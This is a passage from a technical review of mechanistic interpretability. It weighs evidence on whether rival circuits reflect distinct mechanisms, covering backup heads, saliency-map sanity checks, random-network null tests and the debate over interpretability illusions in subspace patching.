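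Yavuz used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

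Each neuron is either patched or not, so a group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Most of the group was usually unnecessary. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and the question. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer in 3 of the 10 questions where patching the full group did so in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

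The model's initial confidence seems to explain much of the difference. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons push it below zero, so the 12 contain two separate sets that can each do this. If the margin starts at 4, nine neurons are needed, and any two sets of nine share at least six, so the same 12 neurons no longer contain two separate sets.

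The real effects were roughly additive, as in this example. Separate alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. The samples are also small, and the search covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so it could not find alternatives elsewhere in the network.

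These neurons also passed the check that the capital-city neurons had failed. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%, so the neurons respond to the content of the question. But this control never supplied the right intermediate answer, "Simba", so part of the original effect must come from disrupting the normal answer.

### Estimates and samples

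Two methods can find different circuits even when they estimate the same effect, so not all disagreement comes from settings measuring different things. EAP-IG and a newer method, relevance patching (RelP), both approximate the effect of patching a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares them on six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did, partly because EAP-IG tends to select the same MLP blocks whatever the task. At least one of the methods must be estimating the effects badly.

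An edge's effect varies between prompts, even when it is measured exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average over all the prompts and corruptions that represent a behaviour. This average can only be estimated from a sample. When they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. It often exceeded the mean when they used attribution patching.

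Averaging over more prompts makes the edge scores more precise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, an average over n independent prompts has a typical relative error of 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 prompts and 1% for 10,000. But a circuit includes only the edges that score above a cut-off, so even a small error in the scores can change many of the included edges if their scores lie close to it.

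Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change with the dataset, on three tasks in three models. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, each repeating some prompts and omitting about 37% of them on average. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with freshly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest that circuits could count as stable if their average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

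Changing the seed had little effect, so random sampling made little difference to Mahale's claims. The two findings are compatible because resampling can replace many edges without changing which layers hold most of them.

Changing the method had larger effects. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a range of years with a later year, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges. One variant took the median score across prompts and used corrupted activations, while the other summed the scores and used mean activations. Only three of the 35 edges found were in both circuits, yet each circuit differed from the full network on about 20% of inputs.

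On IOI the overlaps were equally low, but the circuits from the same model disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of inputs. They were poor explanations, so their differences are weak evidence that several *good* explanations exist. Méloux and colleagues also note that some of the instability may be noise that better estimates would remove.

### Prompts for the same task

The choice of prompts also helps define the behaviour being studied, and a larger sample alone doesn't remove this dependence. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule for the right answer. For instance, IOI prompts could involve three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then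 tested whether it worked nearly as well on a related variant of the same task as that variant's own circuit did.

In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit work on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. A shortfall counted as a failure if it was larger than sampling noise, even if it was small, so some of the failures may be mild.

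Others were severe. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that contain them, and must name the object in a given box. Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, a difference that tests using only first-object questions would not have revealed.

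Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Chen and colleagues had likewise found that the loss and the ablation change how much circuits overlap, so a low overlap is hard to interpret without details of the test.

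More varied prompts don't necessarily lead to a better explanation. Rai and colleagues ran one search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about boxes. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Only 2% of the combined circuit's edges were in neither of the separate circuits. It did well on both tasks by joining parts that serve different tasks, which can't be seen from its faithfulness score.

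## Are rival circuits different mechanisms or one mechanism drawn differently?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different edges are poor evidence of different mechanisms, because two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation. They call it "phantom specialization" when circuits for different inputs have different edges but compute the same thing.

### Copying rare and common words

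Their main task was copying. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, with bands ranging from about 2 to about 100 occurrences per million tokens of training data. A fifth mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times, with fresh words each time, on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

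The rule for the right answer is the same for rare and common words, so a difference between their circuits could mean that the model handles them differently or that the search is sensitive to something irrelevant. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and circuits from different bands by 0.366. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models but never larger than 0.032. Rerunning the search with new words from the same band therefore changed the edges almost as much as switching bands did.

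To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands. These are the average accuracies in the largest model, where a circuit tested on its own group of bands was tested only on the band it came from:

| Circuits found on | Tested on the two rarer bands | Tested on the two commoner bands |
|---|---|---|
| The two rarer bands | 82.9% | 92.1% |
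| The two commoner bands | 71.7% | 90.7% |

Circuits found on rarer words did slightly better on common words than circuits found on common words did. This fits a single mechanism that the search pruned less heavily on rarer words better than it fits a special mechanism for common words, and the circuits found on rarer words were indeed larger. But the circuits found on common words lost about 11 points on rarer words, so some of the edges they lack are useful.

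To test transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues start with the edges found in all five conditions, add the edges they call band-specific, and measure how much the accuracy rises. The paper's summary figure is that the average gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. However, in every model the gain on the original condition equals the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. The added edges therefore seem to include many shared by two, three or four conditions, which we would expect to transfer. There is more direct evidence that the edges found in only one condition are unimportant. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs, and they had an accuracy of zero on their own.

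The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. One subgraph can therefore serve all five conditions. An individual circuit may still lack some of this subgraph's edges, because each edge can be missing from up to two conditions. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The individual circuits must therefore make up for the missing edges in different ways.

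The circuits share a well-known copying mechanism. Some attention heads look at the preceding token, and others, called induction heads, use this information to find an earlier occurrence of a repeated pattern and copy the token that followed it. All five conditions shared between 85% and 100% of this mechanism.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. After "The curtains near the scaffold", for example, the model has to prefer "are" to "is". Again, circuits from different bands transferred well, and edges found in most conditions were enough. But circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred less well than circuits for common nouns, so that part of the copying result does not generalise.

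### Could the tests have missed a difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

This shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that the model retrieves the answer in the same way. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer. They worked best at or near the end of the network, by which point the model may already have retrieved the target word. Two different retrieval methods would pass this test if they produced the result in the same form.

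The positive control is more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying and spared the table, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different components. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer test on these six models:

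| Pair of circuits | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same rule, different runs | 0.789 |
| Different rules | 0.211 |
| Expected from circuit size alone | 0.141 |

The components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect two mechanisms when they differ this clearly. Mechanisms in a pretrained model could share more of their components, and the control doesn't show that the tests would separate those.

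Many earlier studies would have had trouble detecting this, because they tested circuits at what Bayat Makou and colleagues call the source level. If a component contributes even one edge to the circuit, a source-level test leaves all its outgoing edges working, whereas an edge-level test leaves only the selected edges working. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level. These edges are only a small shared core. The full circuits already had an edge-level accuracy of 88%, so a source-level test could have raised their scores by 12 points at most. Even so, a source-level test cannot distinguish two circuits that connect the same components differently.

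### Do rival circuits make the same mistakes?

Varying the analysis settings produces rival circuits on IOI. Mahale rejects phantom specialization as an explanation for them, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. On average, two of these circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.015).

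Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two circuits would reach if their mistakes were unrelated:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two circuits are each right on 90 of 100 prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect them to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. Kappa then depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Shared mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
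|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 100% | 1 |

The 82% agreement is no better than chance here. Mahale's 60% is also close to chance, because a kappa of 0.015 implies chance agreement of about 59.7%.

Some of these circuits hardly perform the task. A third of the specifications that produced a claim gave circuits of only ten edges, and accuracy in the weakest size group was about 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Circuits that perform at chance have no successful mechanism to share, so we can't expect them to agree. But poor performance can't fully explain the disagreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes with accuracy of up to 95%.

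For accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few mistakes. These may come from minor edges the search dropped or from the values the ablation put in their place. Two circuits could find the right name the same way and still fail on different prompts. A low kappa would mean that they are not interchangeable on every prompt, but it would be little evidence of how they get the other 95% right.

The measurement may also be flawed. In the copying study, circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Kappa was 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands but near zero for circuits from the same band, which should have the most in common. One explanation is that circuits from the same band came from different runs, each with its own test prompts. If the analysis matched their results by position, it compared results on different prompts.

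Mahale reused these agreement measures in a study where the random seed selects the prompts. With five seeds, about four in five pairs of circuits would have different seeds, and Mahale doesn't say whether both circuits in a pair were always scored on the same prompts. If they weren't, kappa would be near zero even for two identical circuits.

The search methods also differ, since Mahale used gradient-based methods and Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, on the copying task. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. Some of the disagreement on IOI could therefore come from poor circuits.

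The evidence for a single mechanism is good on the copying task, and Mahale's kappa is not strong enough evidence of several mechanisms on IOI. But the copying result doesn't show that IOI has a single mechanism, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a task that needs only one simple operation. At least one IOI circuit, the three-edge one that seems to work by counting names, probably computes something different. A better comparison would score each pair of circuits on the same prompts by the size of the logit difference, which carries more information than whether the answer was right.

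### Routes that appear only after damage

Wang and colleagues use the term "backup heads" for the IOI heads that start copying the name only after the name movers are removed.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit in the intact network, excluding its influence on later layers. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

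The reason was that later layers compensated. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. MLP blocks in later layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less when the attention heads had raised it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that normally adds 1.0 to the logit would therefore appear to add only about 0.3 in an ablation test.

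Of these two responses, only the attention layer's resembles a rival circuit, because the layer starts to supply the answer by a second route. The MLP blocks just suppress the answer less. The balance between the two changed with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found this kind of repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They don't know what causes it.

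Backup routes are different from parallel routes, which all contribute in normal operation. Suppose A and B each supply evidence for the right answer, and any positive total is enough to produce it:

| Network state | Parallel routes | A with B as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | A adds 2, B adds 2 | A adds 2, B adds 0 |
| A ablated | B adds 2 | B adds 2 |
| B ablated | A adds 2 | A adds 2 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

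In either network, {A} and {B} both pass a test of accuracy. If the routes are parallel, each circuit describes half of what the network normally does. If B is a backup, {B} describes something the network does only after A is ablated, so it explains an ordinary run poorly even though it passes the test. Measuring B's direct effect in the intact network distinguishes the two cases.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B as an example of parallel routes. When that model reasons step by step, several routes produce the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text.

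Whether an explanation should include a backup depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model produced a particular answer can leave it out, but anyone planning to remove a behaviour by disabling a circuit needs to know about it, because the backup may keep the behaviour going.

### Several sufficient parts of one input

A single input can also contain more evidence than a model needs. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for sufficient input subsets. Each is a minimal set of features that keeps the model's score above a threshold τ when every other feature is masked. To find one, their search works backwards:

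1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the score least, and repeat until every feature is masked.
2. Restore features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored features form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and search the remaining features for another. Stop when the remaining features no longer reach τ.

In one long beer review, this procedure found three separate groups of words, each enough by itself for the model to predict a positive aroma rating. A saliency map would have spread its scores over all three groups without showing that any one was enough.

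Carter and colleagues show when such groups reflect the model's structure. Suppose the model's score is the maximum of several scores, each computed from its own group of features. The search then finds exactly those groups, provided that each group's score reaches τ only when all its features are present. The model works like an OR gate in this case, so the redundancy is real. If the model's score is instead the minimum of those scores, as in an AND gate, the search correctly returns one large subset.

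Models that add up evidence are harder to interpret. Take four words that each add 1 to a score that is otherwise zero:

| Threshold τ | Subsets the search returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | four, with one word each |
| 2 | two, with two words each |
| 3 | one, with three words |

The model is the same in every row, so the number of subsets doesn't measure how many reasons there were for its decision. With τ = 2, any of the six pairs would be sufficient. The search returns only two of them because it doesn't let subsets share features, a rule that Carter and colleagues adopted to keep the search feasible and the results readable. As with components A and B earlier, the search order determines which of the tied options it finds.

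The search can also affect the size of a subset. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applies the method to image classifiers. For large photographs, it uses a faster, gradient-based version that masks several pixels at once. The resulting subsets are guaranteed to be sufficient but may be larger than those from the original search, so some of their pixels may be unnecessary.

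Carter and colleagues compared two models in much the same way that Bayat Makou and colleagues later compared circuits. They took the words or pixels that were sufficient for one model's decision and gave them to another model that was about equally accurate. These were usually not enough for the second model to make the same decision, so the two models were relying on different evidence. Testing the subsets only on their own model would not have shown this difference.

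### Redundancy or an artefact of the search?

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of rival circuits. The search may be noisy, several small circuits may express the same function, or the network may contain independent routes. They have direct evidence for the first two and say that only ablating several circuits in a targeted way could establish the third.

The existing ablations don't settle whether rival circuits are different mechanisms. Removing one circuit from the full network reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest, so no route entirely outside that circuit could do the task alone. But two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.385 share about 56% of their edges, so removing one also removes more than half of the other. The network could still contain routes that share some essential edges but are otherwise independent.

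A more informative experiment would keep the shared edges, separately remove the edges found only in circuit A and those found only in circuit B, and then remove both sets together. If the network still performs the task after either separate removal but not the combined one, the two sets can substitute for each other. Their direct effects in the intact network would then show whether they work in parallel or one is a backup for the other. If the network still performs the task after the combined removal, the search may have included edges the network doesn't need, or a third set of edges may be substituting for them.

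Removing parts only one at a time would miss this kind of redundancy, as it would have with the three IOI edges that Chen and colleagues studied.

The search for sufficient input subsets already includes a combined removal, because it continues until the remaining features cannot support the decision. It also needs to be repeated at different thresholds. If two phrases are real alternatives, as in the maximum example, the search should keep finding the same two. If the model is adding up many small pieces of evidence, the groups will merge or split as the threshold changes.

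## What can an internal intervention rule out that a saliency map cannot?

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and the search for sufficient input subsets all run many experiments on a network by changing only its inputs. Attribution patching, which is used to find circuits, only estimates the effect of an internal change from a gradient. So the distinction between causal and correlational explanations doesn't separate circuits from saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) treats both as attempts to answer causal questions about a network.

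### Two networks with the same saliency map

The two kinds of experiment differ in the claims they can test. Consider two small networks that both output |a − b|, the distance between their inputs:

- Network 1 adds p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a).
- Network 2 takes r = max(a, b) and subtracts s = min(a, b).

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every a and b, so occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients give them the same scores. Experiments on a and b alone therefore cannot test the claim that the output is zero for equal inputs because one component cancels another. An internal intervention can test it, because removing the cancelling component should raise the output. At a = b = 1, r and s are both 1 in Network 2, and setting s to zero raises the output from 0 to 1. In Network 1, p and q are already zero, so setting either to zero changes nothing and the claim is false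 for that network.

Input experiments can also refute claims, but only claims about inputs. If deleting a word leaves the prediction unchanged, the model did not need that word to make it. Internal interventions make it possible to refute a claim about a component by changing that component.

Claims about the effect of patching a component are much easier to settle than claims about which circuit is correct. For a given prompt and its corrupted version, a researcher can compute the patching effect exactly. But Méloux and colleagues, who study circuits as statistical estimates, argue that the notion of a single correct circuit is often ill-defined.

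Researchers also usually claim that a circuit is faithful, and an experiment could refute that claim. An exact Shapley value is correct by definition once someone has chosen the value function, so an experiment can refute only what a reader infers from it. This difference is partly due to custom, since researchers can also test saliency scores, for example by measuring their infidelity.

### Randomising the network

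A saliency map should depend on the network it explains. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. One test replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained layer remained. The other trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

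The networks included Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The methods included Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during backpropagation. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps.

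| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The map changes |
| Guided Backprop, Guided GradCAM | The map hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The signs are scrambled, but the map still looks much the same |

The last row shows why judging maps by eye is risky. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated-gradients map. The rank correlation between the original and new scores stayed high when the researchers ignored the scores' signs, but fell to about zero when they kept the signs. Both methods in this row multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from a baseline), so a pixel with a value of 1 will usually get a score of larger magnitude than one with a value of 0.01, even if the gradients are random.

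Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants.

### Criticism of the randomisation tests

A map may stay the same because the task is too simple. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than an untrained one. In one task, they added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

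On these tasks, the Guided Backprop maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. The evidence is mostly example images, but it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a method should depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart, because the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both pass on the new tasks.

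Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise does very well on the test. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, this factor equals the correlation between the patches. Two unrelated patches of random noise score about 0, which counts as the greatest possible sensitivity to the weights. A method whose maps still correlate at 0.5 looks worse, even if it has good reason to keep some of its original map.

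There is often a reason for a faithful map to stay partly unchanged after randomisation. When researchers randomise only the top layers, the lower ones work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give that surface a score of zero both before and after. Some architectures also have connections that skip layers, and Binder and colleagues found that randomising a layer in one such network left many of its outputs similar.

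They also compared methods by blurring the regions each map marked as important and measuring how much the prediction worsened. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than them in the randomisation test.

The argument about lower layers doesn't fully explain the results for Guided Backprop, whose maps barely changed even when no trained layers were left. The lack of change needs a different explanation, such as the simplicity of the images. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a method on a particular task, but passing it shows very little. Both results concern the method in general, so neither shows whether a particular map is right.

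### Testing published circuits

Tests of circuits can reject individual explanations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr, so the right circuit was known in advance. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained transformers: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a docstring circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

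| Test | Requirement | Compiled circuits that passed | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40% to 60% of prompts | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full network's | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 (induction) |
| Minimality | Every edge matters more than an irrelevant edge would | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 (induction, docstring) |

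The minimality test compares the circuit's edges with irrelevant ones. To get irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the average change in the score. They repeat this at least a thousand times. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if there is strong evidence that it matters more than an added edge less than 90% of the time.

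The two circuits that failed this test contained edges they didn't need. The greater-than circuit was just as faithful without about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit without about a fifth. Failing the equivalence test is harder to interpret, because that test counts how often the circuit outscores the full network and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the full network on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

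A circuit passes each test unless the data give strong evidence against it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, so the failures are more informative than the passes. The only two circuits that passed any test also came from very small transformers.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the four circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. All four were more faithful than random circuits of a substantial size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful even than random circuits 90% of the size of the full network. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

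However, the damage done by removal was not a reliable measure. Replacing activations with ones from corrupted prompts made removing the IOI or greater-than circuit appear to hurt performance more than removing the entire network. This did not happen under zero ablation. Similarly, the same neurons can look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling. An intervention can therefore refute a claim about a circuit only if the replacement value suits the claim.

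### The dead salmon

Shi and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons when they test a circuit's edges one by one. Without this correction, some edges could pass by chance, as places in the brain did in a 2009 study of a dead salmon. Researchers put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis at the time, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

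In a December 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability is at a similar stage to early brain imaging. Interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon is an untrained network with random weights. Saliency methods, circuit searches and probes (simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations) have all produced plausible explanations of such networks. In one example, a probe used the activations of an untrained BERT, a transformer language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive.

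Their remedy applies to any interpretability method. A researcher runs it on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then counts the number k of random copies whose explanations score at least as well. The p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the trained network must beat all 20 to reach the usual 5% threshold.

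In a test of probes on film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. Much of the probe performance that seemed to come from training was therefore also possible without it.

The test could check both circuits and saliency maps for the same fault, scoring a circuit by its faithfulness and a saliency map by how well its scores match the measured effects of interventions. The paper's own experiments cover only probes. The test can't choose between rival explanations, however. If circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce a trained network's behaviour and nothing comparable exists in the random copies, both pass. Méloux and colleagues accept this and call the test "a very low bar".

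### A patch that creates what it seems to find

The interventions so far have replaced whole components or the connections between them. Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, however, so researchers also patch a single direction in a component's activations. A direction v assigns a weight to each neuron, and the weights give it a length of 1. If p is the amount of activation along v, the patched activation is

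old activation + (p in the source run − p in the old run) · v.

The patch changes only the component along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which this patch changes the output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed along a direction the network doesn't normally use. Their toy example has three hidden units and simply outputs its input x:

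| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | x | 0 |
| H2 | 0 | 2 |
| H3 | x | 1 |

Only H3 carries x to the output. H1 also carries x but doesn't affect the output, and H2 could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1, so that the units are (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run on x = 5 along the direction that weights H1 and H2 equally. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network would give the same output for x = 5, yet H3 is still 1. The patch has used the variation in H1 to activate H2, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

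Setting H1 and H2 to zero together exposes the problem, because every output stays the same, whereas setting H3 to zero makes every output zero. But the choice of intervention matters here too. If we removed only the activation along the patched direction, a run on x = 5 would go from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output would fall to 0, making the direction look necessary as well as sufficient.

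Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in real models. In GPT-2 small, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in IOI prompts, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes very little to the circuit. The effect also occurred with factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues argue that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components will contain such a direction.

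They don't reject patching altogether. They also used the known IOI circuit to find a direction that does encode the name positions, and confirmed with further experiments that the network uses it.

### Is it an illusion?

Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They first criticise the method for identifying an illusion. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a remainder, then patch only the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, they classify the original direction as illusory.

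Wu and colleagues apply this to H3, the unit that determines the output in the toy example. Patching H3 from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only its remainder changes the output to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. The method would therefore wrongly reject H3.

This counterexample depends on a technical detail. Wu and colleagues note that the original code stretches the remainder to a length of 1 before patching, and they state that this makes the supposed illusion larger. Working through the example gives the opposite result:

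| Direction | Output after patching all of it | Remainder only | Remainder stretched to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| H3 alone | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |

Both directions look illusory without stretching, H3 slightly more so, but neither looks illusory with stretching. The method can't separate the two directions in either case, because the toy network has a single output and every remainder points the same way. The example is therefore a poor guide to how the method performs on larger networks.

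Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between 0.0% and 4.2%, even though GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much a patch reduced the logit difference between the names. A patch that lowers this difference from 3 to 1 counts as a large effect by that measure but doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, and report values around 85% in their own study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning problem.

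They also reject the word "illusion" and describe the effect as a fact about how networks distribute information. The toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues offer a similar description, in which two parts of a component carry the same information and normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain such pairs for a reason.

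The two groups largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an explanation should include a pathway that affects the output only after a patch. A similar question arises about whether to include backup heads. If the aim is to explain an ordinary run of the toy network, Makelov and colleagues have the better case, because H2 is zero on every input.

### How flexible can the translation be?

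To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers must translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, almost any algorithm can match a network. Méloux and colleagues cite this work as proof that existing methods for making such comparisons can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

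A small example shows how a free choice of translation weakens the test. Suppose a network computes XOR by storing both input bits in one number, h = 2a + b. Its later layers output 1 if h is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. We can translate h into the variables of two different algorithms:

| h | First algorithm: a, b | Second algorithm: "at least one is on", "both are on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | no, no |
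| 1 | 0, 1 | yes, no |
| 2 | 1, 0 | yes, no |
| 3 | 1, 1 | yes, yes |

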